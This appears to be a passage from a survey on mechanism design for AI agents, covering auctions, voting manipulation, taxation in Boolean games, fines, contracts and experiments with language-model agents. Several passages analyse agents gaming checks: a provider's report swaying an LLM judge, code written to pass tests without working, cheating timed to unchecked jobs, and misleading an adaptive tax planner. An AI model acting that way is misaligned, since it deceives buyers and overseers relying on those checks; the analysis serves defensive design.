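All of these mechanisms require agents to report numbers. A language-model agent may be unable to do this, because nobody can list its owner's value for every text it might write. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues use the models themselves instead of such a list. For example, suppose several advertisers want to influence one piece of advertising copy. Each has a language model that encodes its preferences, and each submits a single number as its bid. The mechanism writes the text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, combining the models' preferences for the next token according to the bids. Dütting and colleagues proved that two desirable incentive properties are equivalent to a monotonicity condition on how the mechanism combines the models. This condition allows a form of second-price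 payment.

Allocating work is harder, since the agents describe their own skills and the buyer cannot easily check them. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) auctions the individual steps of a reasoning problem to models and tools. An overconfident model would win too often if the auction relied on the model's own confidence, so Agora uses a calibrated estimate of its competence instead. On five benchmarks, Agora matched or beat several other ways of choosing among the same models. These results are evidence that it assigns steps well, but they don't rule out that a separately owned agent could profit by gaming the calibration.

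*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that agents are strategic. Each agent reports how relevant it is to a task, and a fixed number of agents with the highest reports are selected, so any agent that wants a place has a reason to exaggerate. The proposed mechanism keeps this selection rule and adds a Groves payment, backed by audits of a few reports. The payment is meant to widen the gap between what an agent earns by reporting honestly and what it earns from a lie that changes who is selected, so that small errors in running the mechanism do not make lying more profitable. An agent can also overstate its ability and then work only when doing so benefits it. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) therefore looks for contracts under which honest reporting followed by effort pays at least as well as any such combination, on average over the other agents' types.

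When reports are free text, the judge becomes a weak point too. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) describes a buyer who wants to move a production system to new infrastructure. Providers submit reports with claims about their skills, a plan and a forecast of how the move will go. The buyer could ask one language model to read the reports, choose a provider, decide afterwards whether the work succeeded, and set the payment. But the model would then see the winning provider's report when it judged the work, so a persuasive report could earn money for bad work.

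Della Penna's remedy lets the reports influence whom the buyer hires but prevents each provider's report from affecting the verdict that determines its own pay. That verdict should rest on outside evidence, such as hidden tests, records of what the software did, or a later audit. The VCG proof relies on a similar separation, in which an agent's report may change the outcome but not the term *W*₋ᵢ in its own payment.

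In practice, the separation between the report and the judge will be imperfect, and Della Penna calculates how much this weakens the incentive to be honest. Let *L* be the range of possible payments, and let *ε* be the largest difference, for any verdict, between the probability that the actual judge gives it and the probability that a judge whom the report cannot influence would give it. Then the advantage of honesty over the best lie shrinks by at most 2*Lε*, and it shrinks by the full amount in the worst case. Half of this loss comes from reports that sway the judge, and half from reports that pander to a bias the judge already has.

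Suppose payments range from $0 to $100 and *ε* is 5%, so the loss from a swayed judge is at most $10. If the provider could also gain up to $20 by influencing the hiring decision, honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy when its advantage under a perfectly separated judge exceeds $30. An advantage of $25 is too small, but doubling all the payments would raise it to $50 and the threshold only to $40, because the $20 gain stays the same. If the original advantage is only $8, no increase in payments will be enough, since the possible loss grows faster than the advantage. The buyer then has to improve the judge. Basing a random half of the verdicts on fully independent evidence would cut the loss from $10 to $5, and larger payments could then raise the advantage above the threshold.

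## Voting and other rules that use no payments

VCG relies on payments, which some systems can't use. *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games* (2015) quotes the economists James Schummer and Rakesh Vohra, who attribute this to ethical objections, as in political decisions, and legal ones, as in organ donation. Software agents may also have no money to spend, or may belong to departments of one company that don't bill each other.

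Without payments, a designer cannot find out how much an agent cares, because agents can exaggerate freely. If one agent says its preferred plan is worth 50 to it, another can claim 500 for a rival plan, and the designer can trust neither number. Designers therefore usually ask agents only to rank the plans. Three agents that slightly prefer one plan can then outvote two agents for which that plan is a disaster.

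### What one ballot can do

Letting voters rank the alternatives doesn't guarantee honest voting either. Under the Borda count with three alternatives, each ballot gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. Suppose three voters prefer A to B to C, two prefer B to C to A, and ties go to A. If everyone votes honestly, B beats A by 7 points to 6. But if one of the first three voters ranks C above B, B drops to 6 points and A, that voter's favorite, wins the tie.

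| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One A voter reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |

That voter prefers B to C, but gets its favourite by pretending otherwise. If all three A voters put B last, the two B voters, who prefer C to A, can retaliate by ranking C first. C then wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for B, although all five voters prefer B to C.

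A different way of counting points would not remove the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in papers of 1973 and 1975. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the theorem for rules that always pick a single winner without using chance, when there are at least three alternatives and voters may rank them in any order. Every such rule has at least one of these defects:

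- one fixed voter's favourite always wins;
- some alternative cannot win, whatever the ballots;
- in some situation, a voter gains by misreporting its preferences.

Most designers will accept only the last defect. Adding rounds to the procedure doesn't avoid the theorem. If a procedure with several rounds gave every agent a dominant strategy, then by the revelation principle a strategy-proof voting rule could produce the same outcomes, and the theorem applies to that rule.

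The theorem leaves open how often a profitable lie exists, how hard it is to find and how much harm it does. It does not apply when there are only two alternatives, where majority voting is strategy-proof. It also does not cover rules that use chance, but Gibbard showed in 1977 that these add few possibilities. Every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules under which either at most one voter's ballot counts or at most two alternatives can win.

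Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, describe a lottery that draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. No voter can influence the draw, so an honest ranking is always best. But with ten alternatives, one that would beat every other head to head is drawn, and so wins, only a fifth of the time. They also describe a rule that banishes every voter whose ballot could have changed the winner, so that the result no longer matters to that voter. This rule is strategy-proof, but it may have to banish more than half of the electorate.

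### Preferences that lie along a line

The theorem assumes that any ranking is possible, but sometimes a designer can rule some rankings out. Suppose five companies' agents must choose where to build a shared depot on a road 100 km long. The companies' sites are at kilometres 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80, and each agent wants the depot as near as possible to its own site. These preferences are called single-peaked, which means that each agent has one best point and, on either side of it, prefers nearer locations to farther ones.

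If the rule takes the average of the reports, honest reports put the depot at 40. The agent at 60 can move it to 48 by reporting 100. If the rule takes the median, the depot goes to 30, and reporting 100 changes nothing because the agent was already above the median. It can move the median only by reporting below 30. A report of 15, for example, moves the depot to 20, which is farther from the agent's site. The same argument works for every agent, whatever the others report, so the median is strategy-proof. As *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) notes, Duncan Black had already observed that a majority would choose the median.

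Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 which rules the designer can choose from. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) states his result for *n* agents on a line. If a rule is strategy-proof, treats all agents alike and never picks a point when another would suit some agents better and none worse, it must pick the median of the *n* reports and *n* − 1 "phantom" reports, which the designer fixes in advance. With two phantoms at each end of the road, the depot still goes to kilometre 30. With all four at kilometre 0, it goes to the leftmost site, at kilometre 10.

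The median also minimises the total distance, which is 110 km here. But it leaves the company at 80 with a distance of 50 km, and a designer might care more about minimising the longest distance. The best point would then be 45, halfway between the outermost sites, where no company is more than 35 km away. But a rule that picks the midpoint isn't strategy-proof, because the company at 80 could report 100 and pull the depot to 55.

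In 2009, Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz asked how close a strategy-proof rule can come to such a goal, a programme they called approximate mechanism design without money. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) reports their results for the longest distance. Choosing the median or the leftmost site never makes this distance more than twice the optimum, and no deterministic strategy-proof rule can guarantee a lower ratio. In the example, the leftmost site leaves the farthest company 70 km away, twice the optimal 35 km.

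A lottery can reduce that factor to 3/2, which is the best possible. It picks the leftmost report with probability 1/4, the rightmost with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. The agent at 80 can still report 100 and bring the midpoint 10 km closer, which reduces its expected distance by 5 km. But the rightmost report is then 20 km from its real site, which adds 5 km to its expected distance, so the lie gains nothing. This calculation assumes that agents care about expected distance, while the median requires only single-peaked preferences.

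The depot is an unusually easy case. If it could be anywhere on a map instead of along a road, a designer could take the median of each coordinate separately, but this would no longer guarantee the smallest total distance. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems* (2026) still lists the best achievable ratios for a general family of goals in the plane as an open question. A designer also cannot make preferences single-peaked by rejecting all other ballots, which, as Conitzer and Walsh point out, just forces some voters to misreport. The median rule also requires that each participant submit only one report, since an agent with enough extra identities could put the median wherever it liked.

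### Making manipulation hard to compute

Computer scientists instead accepted that profitable lies exist and tried to make them too hard to find. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, assumed the worst case for the designer, in which the manipulator knows every other ballot.

They first showed that many familiar rules offer no such protection. A manipulator can put its favourite first and then fill each lower place with any candidate that can go there without beating the favourite. In the Borda example, the A voter puts A first and tries B second, but B would then win 7 to 6. C can safely go second, which leaves B last. The method never has to undo a choice, and it finds a winning ballot whenever one exists. It works for Borda, plurality voting and several rules based on head-to-head contests, including Copeland's, which counts how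 many rivals each candidate beats.

The method fails if ties under Copeland's rule go to the candidate whose defeated rivals have the highest scores, a tie-break that chess federations have used, because ranking a candidate higher may help whoever beat that candidate. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a successful manipulation exists under this rule is NP-complete. Their proof uses elections with many pairs of exactly tied candidates. The manipulator's ballot decides each tie, so *k* pairs allow 2ᵏ combinations of results. Each pair represents a true-or-false variable in a logic puzzle, and the manipulator's favourite wins only if the chosen results solve the puzzle.

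In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved a similar result for the single transferable vote, a rule widely used in public elections and known as instant runoff when there is one winner. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice. A manipulator may therefore want to keep a weak candidate in the race. Suppose six voters rank A first, four rank B, A, C and four rank C, B, A, with ties again going to the earlier letter. C is eliminated first, and B beats A by 8 to 6. If one A voter ranks C first, B is eliminated instead, and A beats C by 9 to 5. This manipulation is easy to find with three candidates, but with many, each elimination can change all the later ones.

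NP-completeness describes only how hard the worst cases become as the number of candidates grows. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this and conceded that good shortcuts would make their idea less useful in practice. Conitzer and Walsh describe one such shortcut, an algorithm for the single transferable vote whose work grows roughly as 1.62 to the power of the number of candidates, multiplied by the number of voters. For twenty candidates, the first factor is about 15,500, compared with about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. In Walsh's tests, the algorithm often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of candidates.

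Conitzer and Sandholm explained why attempts to design a rule that is usually hard to manipulate had failed. Their algorithm starts with any ballot and notes who wins. For each other candidate in turn, it then tries a ballot with that candidate first and the current winner last, and stops when the winner changes. It needs at most one trial ballot per candidate. It always succeeds if two conditions hold:

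- the manipulator can make exactly two candidates win;
- if a candidate still loses to the current winner when the manipulator ranks it first and that winner last, no other ballot could have elected it.

A rule that meets both conditions in most manipulable elections therefore can't be hard to manipulate in most of them. The first condition usually holds because three candidates are rarely all within one vote of winning. The second roughly requires that support help a candidate. In simulated elections with three candidates, one manipulator and moderately noisy preferences, the share that met both conditions approached 100% for every common rule as the number of voters grew. With completely random ballots, it still exceeded 70%.

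Later theorems address a different hope, that manipulable elections might themselves be extremely rare. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, studied rules that treat all alternatives alike, with *n* voters and *q* ≥ 4 alternatives. If all ballots are equally likely, a profitable lie exists with probability at least

10⁻⁴ *ε*² *n*⁻³ *q*⁻³⁰,

where *ε* measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) covers the case of three, and *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) drops the requirement of equal treatment. These results show that the probability cannot shrink exponentially as elections grow. They are no use as estimates, though: for ten voters and four alternatives, the formula guarantees less than one chance in 10²⁵.

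Conitzer and Walsh report a more practical threshold for groups, which is the square root of the number of voters. Under a very large class of rules and some assumptions about how ballots are distributed, a coalition whose size grows more slowly than this almost never has the power to change the result, while one that grows faster almost always does. In an election with 10,000 voters, the square root is 100, and one owner could easily run that many agents.

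### Voters that can run a program

The computational difficulty of manipulating a vote offers very little protection when the voters are capable AI agents. Five options have only 120 possible rankings, so an agent that can write and run a short program can test them all, however hard the rule is to manipulate in theory. For longer lists, it can use published algorithms.

A manipulating agent still needs to know how the others will vote. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate eight voting rules with only partial information, such as which candidate a majority prefers in each pair. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks easily learned to exploit Borda but gained little under instant runoff, although a manipulator with full information could gain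 a good deal under that rule. They also learned to manipulate Nanson's rule, a variant of Borda that is NP-hard to manipulate, under two of the three models of voters' preferences. Keeping ballots secret therefore looks like a better defence than choosing a rule that is computationally hard to manipulate. Secrecy may be a weaker defence among language-model agents that share an underlying model, since each could guess the others' ballots by working out how it would vote in their place.

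Nobody seems to have measured how often language-model agents find these lies. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) found no peer-reviewed study that reported such rates. Their paper, *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, introduces a test with 600 small elections, half of them manipulable, but gives only baselines. In the manipulable elections, a random ballot produced a better winner for the voter 22% of the time. The rate was 13% under Borda and 30% under instant runoff, so instant runoff was easier to manipulate by luck, despite the famous proof that manipulating it is computationally hard. Random voting was still a poor strategy, because the times it backfired cancelled nearly all of the gain.

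The evidence is better for matching, which also uses no payments. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had agents built on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank places in a market with five places and five applicants, where everyone's preferences were known to all. One of the rules tested was deferred acceptance, under which applicants apply in order of preference and each place keeps its best applicant so far. Ranking the places truthfully is a dominant strategy for applicants under this rule. The agents did so considerably more often than people in a comparable experiment, where 45% to 55% ranked truthfully.

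However, their honesty did not closely match the theory. In some of the job-market settings, fewer than half the outcomes were efficient under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof rule that lets applicants trade their priorities. Honest rankings would have made all of them efficient, so some agents must have misreported when they had nothing to gain. GPT-5.2 also ran with its reasoning switched off, so its honesty is weak evidence of what an agent would do if its owner told it to win and gave it time to calculate. If only some owners did that, the others would lose influence without knowing it.

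## Taxes, fines and contracts that steer what agents do

Auctions and voting rules determine outcomes from what agents report. But an agent can also do damage without reporting anything, like the agents that flooded a shared link until its operator charged them 2 for doing so.

In *Designing Incentives for Boolean Games*, Endriss, Kraus and colleagues (2011) asked what such charges can achieve in general. The longer journal version, *Incentive engineering for Boolean games* by Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013), gives the fullest account. In a Boolean game, each agent controls some true-or-false variables and has a goal, a logical formula that may also include variables other agents control. Setting a variable can cost the agent something. An agent prefers any outcome that meets its goal to any that doesn't, and only then looks for the lowest cost.

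An outside principal, such as the operator of the platform the agents run on, has its own objective and can impose a taxation scheme, which taxes chosen settings of chosen variables. The principal already knows the agents' goals and costs, so the agents don't have to report them.

### A tax that nobody pays

In the paper's main example, agent 1 wants *q* to be true, and agent 2 wants *q* or *r* to be true. Agent 2 controls both variables. For instance, *q* could stand for publishing some data in a format that everyone can read, and *r* for publishing it in agent 2's own format. Making *q* true costs agent 2 ten, and everything else is free. Agent 2 therefore makes only *r* true, and agent 1 cannot prevent this.

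A tax of exactly 10 on making *r* true would leave agent 2 indifferent between *q* and *r*. Any higher tax would make *q* the cheaper way to reach its goal.

| Agent 2's choice | Its goal | Cost without a tax | Cost with a tax of 11 on *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only *q* true | Met | 10 | 10 |
| Only *r* true | Met | 0 | 11 |
| Both true | Met | 10 | 21 |
| Neither true | Not met | 0 | 0 |

Agent 2 now makes only *q* true, and both agents meet their goals. The principal collects nothing because agent 2 no longer makes the taxed choice. Agent 2 is still 10 worse off than before.

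The bottom row costs agent 2 nothing, but agent 2 doesn't choose it, and no tax could change that. Wooldridge and colleagues write an agent's payoff as

*u*ᵢ = 1 + μᵢ − *e*ᵢ if the agent meets its goal, and *u*ᵢ = −*e*ᵢ if it does not,

where *e*ᵢ is the agent's cost plus tax, and μᵢ is the value of *e*ᵢ for its most expensive choice. With the tax of 11, μᵢ is 21, and the four rows are worth 12, 11, 1 and 0 to agent 2. If the principal raises the tax to a million, μᵢ rises with it. Meeting the goal is always worth at least 1 and missing it at most 0, so no tax moves an agent off a goal that it can reach. The paper compares this to a person whose goal is to stay alive.

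This limit can lower the group's total payoff. In an example from the 2011 version, agent 1 has to spend 20 to reach its goal alone. Agents 2 and 3 could meet that goal at an extra cost of 1 each, which would raise the sum of payoffs from 5 to 16, but they would have to give up their own goals, and no tax can make them do that. The assumption is extreme, since most owners would abandon a task if it became expensive enough, but it suits a program built to finish its task whatever the cost.

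### One good equilibrium, or only good ones

The principal's objective is also a formula. A taxation scheme weakly implements the objective if at least one Nash equilibrium of the taxed game satisfies it. The scheme strongly implements the objective if the taxed game has at least one Nash equilibrium and every such equilibrium satisfies the objective.

Wooldridge and colleagues found a simple test for the weak version. There must be an outcome that satisfies the objective and in which no agent that misses its goal could reach it by changing only its own choices. The principal can then keep the agents at that outcome by taxing every other setting. The tax never needs to be much larger than the highest total cost any agent could run up, which is 10 in the example above.

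Sometimes no tax can produce an equilibrium. Suppose two agents each control a switch, and one wants the switches to match while the other wants them to differ. Whatever the settings, the agent whose goal is unmet can reach it by flipping its own switch.

If both agents want the switches to match and the principal wants both switches on, weak implementation is easy, but strong implementation is impossible because "both off" is also an equilibrium. An agent that flipped its switch alone would no longer achieve its goal, so no tax can remove that equilibrium. An announcement might get both agents to switch at once, but a tax works on each agent separately.

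Removing bad equilibria can create a worse one. *Characterising the Manipulability of Boolean Games* (Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge, 2017) gives an example with three agents. In its best equilibrium, all three meet their goals at no cost. The game has two other equilibria, A and B in the table, which the principal would like to remove. Outcome C is not an equilibrium at first.

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
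|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goal missed, cost 0 | Goal met, cost 3 | Goal met, cost 1 |
| B | Goal met, cost 5 | Goal missed, cost 0 | Goal met, cost 1 |
| C | Goal missed, cost 1 | Goal missed, cost 1 | Goal met, cost 2 |

Agent 1 can switch between A and C, and agent 2 can switch between B and C. With any other move, an agent would lose a goal it has already met. To make A and B unstable, the principal has to tax agent 1 in A and agent 2 in B until both prefer C. But then neither wants to leave C, which is worse for all three agents than A or B. No tax scheme can avoid this, because any tax that makes agent 1 leave A also stops it from going back.

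Harrenstein and colleagues worked out exactly when taxes that may depend on the whole outcome can remove all equilibria from a trap, which is a set of outcomes that no tax could give an agent a reason to leave. The principal can do this only if the trap contains a loop of possible moves by at least two agents. Taxes can then keep the agents moving around the loop. A single agent can't be kept moving this way, because it would have to prefer each outcome to the one before it and so end up preferring the first outcome to itself.

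It is hard to determine whether a suitable tax exists. Wooldridge and colleagues proved that this problem, called weak implementation, is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP. A proposed solution to an NP problem can be checked quickly. Checking one here requires searching for a choice that would be better for some agent, and an agent with *n* variables has 2ⁿ possible choices. If every goal is a list of alternatives, each of which requires certain variables to be true or false, the check becomes easy and the problem is only NP-complete.

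The paper gives the same class for strong implementation, but its proof does not seem to establish this. Strong implementation requires a tax such that, for every outcome that violates the objective, some agent has a better choice. That adds a third layer of search. The proof shows only that the problem is at least as hard as Σ₂ᵖ and no harder than Σ₃ᵖ, the next level up.

### Taxes with a memory

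*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) extended the model to games that go on forever. Goals concern the whole course of play, and agents consider their average cost per round. In one example, two robots on a grid have only one goal, which is never to crash into each other. Idling meets that goal as well as anything else does, so the principal has to use taxes to get them to pick apples and carry them to a basket.

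A fixed scheme always charges the same amount for the same moves in the same situation. A dynamic scheme can also take into account what happened earlier. Suppose a robot can leave its depot by the main door or the fire exit, and either way it reaches the same yard, where it works from then on. The robot pays a fixed tax on the fire exit only once, so the tax averages out to zero over endless rounds. A fixed tax on working in the yard applies whichever way the robot came. But a dynamic scheme can charge the robot 1 per round in the yard if it used the fire exit and nothing if it used the door, so the robot always uses the door.

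Hyland and colleagues proved that dynamic schemes achieve strictly more than fixed ones when every equilibrium has to satisfy the principal's objective. When one good equilibrium is enough, dynamic schemes have no advantage, because a fixed tax can make all actions cost the same and so preserve every equilibrium that the agents' goals allow, including any good one. Deciding whether a good equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time required can grow as an exponential of an exponential. Deciding whether a scheme can make every equilibrium good is at least as hard, and they suspect that it is harder.

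The problem is easier if agents care only about maximising their average payoff. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal that gives such agents rewards from a limited budget. For one useful family of objectives, the weak problem is NP-complete and the strong one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

In one paper's opening example, two robots have to cross a small grid to opposite corners. Each has two shortest routes, through one of two middle squares, and they may collide if they pick the same square. Both robots are indifferent between their routes, so the dangerous combinations are equilibria too. A small reward to one robot for using the first square, and to the other for using the second, would make that safe combination the only equilibrium.

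The principal has to pay a reward every time it works, but may never have to collect a tax that works. The operator of the shared link could replace its charge of 2 with a reward of slightly more than 1 for keeping to the agreed rate. Keeping to the rate would still be the dominant strategy, but the operator would pay out more than 2 in every round. *K-Implementation* (2011) studies how small the principal's total payment can be and shows that even deciding whether a given budget is enough to bring about a desired set of outcomes is NP-hard.

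### Taxes found by trial and error

The right taxes are often too hard to calculate exactly, so a principal may prefer to learn them by experiment. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models play a population of workers, and a planner sets marginal tax rates modelled on the American federal brackets. The workers adapt for a simulated tax year before the planner may change the rates. *TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model to set taxes in a simulated economy, and reports more equality without much loss of productivity. Human taxpayers might respond differently from simulated ones. The method may be better suited to taxing language-model agents, because the principal can experiment on the same models it will govern.

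But a planner that adjusts taxes to what it observes gives agents a reason to mislead it. In the example with *q* and *r*, suppose agent 2 keeps making *r* true despite the tax of 11. It pays 1 more per round than it would by switching to *q*. If the planner concludes after five rounds that the tax doesn't work and drops it, agent 2 has lost 5 but saves 10 in every later round.

### When the principal cannot see the action

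All of these taxes work only if the principal can see what each agent does. Often it can't, for example when an agent passes off a guess as the result of a computation. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard.

The simplest remedy is to check some of the work and fine agents that cheated. Suppose cheating gains an agent *g*, the principal detects it with probability *d*, and the fine is *F*. An agent that cares about its average payoff has no reason to cheat if

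*dF* ≥ *g*.

If the gain from cheating, *g*, is 50 and the fine is 1,000, the principal has to detect at least 5% of cheating to deter it. If the principal can't collect more than 200, it has to detect at least 25%. High fines look attractive because checking is expensive. If each check costs 4 and always catches a cheat, the principal spends an average of 0.20 per job with the fine of 1,000 and 1 per job with the fine of 200. Gary Becker made this trade-off between fines and detection central to the economics of crime in 1968.

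In practice, the fine can't exceed what the principal can collect from a deposit or from the agent's owner, if anyone can identify the owner. If the principal can also take back the gain when it catches a cheat, the agent keeps *g* only if it escapes detection, so the condition becomes *d*(*F* + *g*) ≥ *g*. With a fine of 200, a detection rate of 20% is then enough.

Mistaken convictions make the problem harder. Suppose a check always catches a cheat but also convicts 10% of the honest agents it examines. Honest agents then risk a fine too, so cheating adds less to an agent's risk. To deter a gain of 50, the frequency of checks multiplied by the fine has to rise from 50 to about 55.6. An honest agent then loses about 5.6 per job on average, whatever the combination of fines and checks. If the fine is high, say 1,000, honest agents rarely have to pay it, but a single fine may bankrupt a small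 owner.

An agent can also exploit the way the principal checks. If one inspection with a 25% chance of detection covers ten jobs and carries a single fine of 200, an agent that cheats on all ten gains 500 and pays an average fine of 50. The principal therefore has to fine each offence separately. It also has to keep the checks unpredictable, since an agent that can tell which jobs the principal will check can cheat on all the others, however high the average detection rate.

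The formula treats *g* as a sum of money. No finite fine is large enough to deter an agent that puts its goal above any cost, as agents in a Boolean game do. The principal may not know whether it is dealing with such an agent.

### Paying for results

A buyer who can't see the work may still see whether it succeeded, and can make payment depend on that. Suppose careful work costs an agent 10 and succeeds 80% of the time, while careless work costs nothing and succeeds 40% of the time. With a bonus *b* for success, the agent works carefully if

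0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*,

so the bonus has to be at least 25. In general, it has to be at least the cost of effort divided by the amount that effort adds to the chance of success.

The buyer then pays 20 on average for effort that costs the agent 10. It could recover the difference by paying 15 for success and charging the agent 10 for failure, which keeps the gap between the two results at 25. But the agent may have no money, or its owner may be unwilling to take the risk. If the buyer can't charge for failure, some worthwhile work doesn't get done. Careful work raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, so it is worth its cost of 10 whenever success is worth more than 25. But the buyer gains from offering the bonus only if success is worth more than 50 to it, because it can otherwise pay nothing and accept the 40% chance.

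An agent can defeat such a contract by producing evidence of success without actually succeeding. Suppose the buyer runs a set of tests on a piece of software, and the agent can spend 2 to write code that has a 90% chance of passing them but does little else. Under the bonus of 25, this trick earns the agent 20.5 on average, compared with 10 for careful work, and a larger bonus would widen the gap.

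Better evidence helps. If the buyer uses tests the agent has not seen, and the trick passes only 30% of the time, the trick earns 5.5 and careful work is again the better choice. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that evidence can improve a contract whenever it reveals something about the agent's effort that the result alone does not.

### Free-riding in teams

Results are a poorer guide when several agents produce them together. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses a standard example in which each of *N* agents invests between 0 and 1 in a common project. The project returns 1.2 times the total investment, and the agents share the return equally. If everyone invests 1, each agent gains 0.2. But an agent that invests 1 gets back only 1.2/*N* from its own investment, so each agent does better by investing nothing and taking a share of the return on what the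 others invest.

If the agents can see one another's investments, a contract can correct this by making each agent pay the others a fixed amount for every unit it holds back. Investing becomes worthwhile once that amount reaches 1 − 1.2/*N*.

| Agents | What an agent gets back from investing 1 | Payment needed per unit held back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

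If the agents can see only the total, they don't know who should pay. Holmström proved in 1982 that such a team can't solve the problem with any rule that always divides the whole return among its members. An agent puts in the right amount of effort only if it receives the full value of any extra effort, and a team can't give the full value to each of several agents at once.

An outsider can make full investment an equilibrium. Suppose four agents can each invest 1, and they agree that an outsider will keep everything if the total falls below 4. An agent that holds back keeps its 1 but loses the 1.2 it would have received, so it does better to invest if the others do. However, the outsider collects 3.6 if one agent holds back, which gives it plenty of money to bribe an agent to do so. Investing nothing is also an equilibrium, since no agent can reach the required total alone.

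### Contracts that the agents propose themselves

In most of these schemes, a principal designs the incentives, but agents can also offer one another payments. *Endogenous games with goals* (2013) notes that these side payments raise strategic questions that taxes set from outside do not, because each agent chooses its offers to serve its own interests.

Christoffersen and colleagues studied binding contracts that agents propose to each other. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. One agent proposes a contract under which a defector pays 1.5 to a cooperator. A lone defector then gets −1.5 instead of 0, and the cooperator gets −1.5 instead of −3, so each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Both agents expect −1 with the contract and −2 without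 it, so both sign.

They proved that in games where everyone can see everything, a wide enough range of possible contracts maximizes social welfare in every equilibrium that does not depend on empty threats. One agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the others accept if they do at least as well as they would without a contract. The proposer keeps whatever is left over, so it wants the total to be as large as possible.

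But the proposer also takes the entire gain. If two or more agents can make proposals, the guarantee fails, because an agent can use one contract to raise its payoff from rejecting the next. The contract also requires a way to identify who deviated, either from the actions themselves or, if each agent's deviation leaves a different trace, from what happens afterwards.

The experiments used small neural networks that learned by trial and error, in groups of two, four and eight. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led to the highest possible total reward at all three group sizes. Agents that trained separately and agents that could give each other gifts but couldn't commit to them in advance both settled into a poor equilibrium.

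In Cleanup, a harder game, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, and agents earn nothing for cleaning it. The contract paid an agent for each piece of waste it removed. With four and eight agents, ordinary training did badly, possibly because the agents had to choose contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues then trained the agents first to act under random contracts, and afterwards to propose and accept contracts. This raised the total reward to at least the level reached when a single controller ran all the agents. However, the researchers had designed the form of the contract for each game by hand.

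Language models can write their own contracts. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in *CoopEval*, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games where selfish play hurts the group. Under the contract rules, each agent proposed a set of payments that depended on the players' actions. The agents then voted on the proposals, and each could accept or reject the winning proposal before playing. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully.

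| Model | No contracts | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.80 |

In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, contracts raised the average from 7% to 80% of the way to full cooperation. Mediators, to which agents can hand over their decisions, raised it to 70%. The gains from contracts were uneven. A score above 1 means that a model earned more than it would have under full cooperation. Claude was sometimes too generous to models that defected. The scores for Claude and Qwen varied a lot between games, so their order in the table means little.

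Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. Without contracts, the average fell to 0.02. With contracts, it rose to almost exactly 1, as the models that had defected under them lost users. This suggests that competition between self-interested owners need not destroy cooperation if their agents can sign binding contracts. But the test software monitored every action and transferred the points automatically, so agents could not hide their actions or leave debts unpaid.

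The theory also guarantees less here than it does with a single proposer. Tewolde and colleagues proved that a cooperative equilibrium exists under their contract rules, but so does one in which every agent rejects the contract and defects. In the terms used for Boolean games, the contracts implement cooperation weakly, so reaching the cooperative equilibrium depended on the models.

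## Mechanisms that the agents must carry out themselves

The mechanisms so far relied on someone trustworthy to collect the bids, count the ballots or levy the taxes. Many networks have no such party, so the participants themselves pass on one another's messages, compute the result and do the work it requires. Each of these jobs gives them a way to cheat, even if they report their own costs and values honestly.

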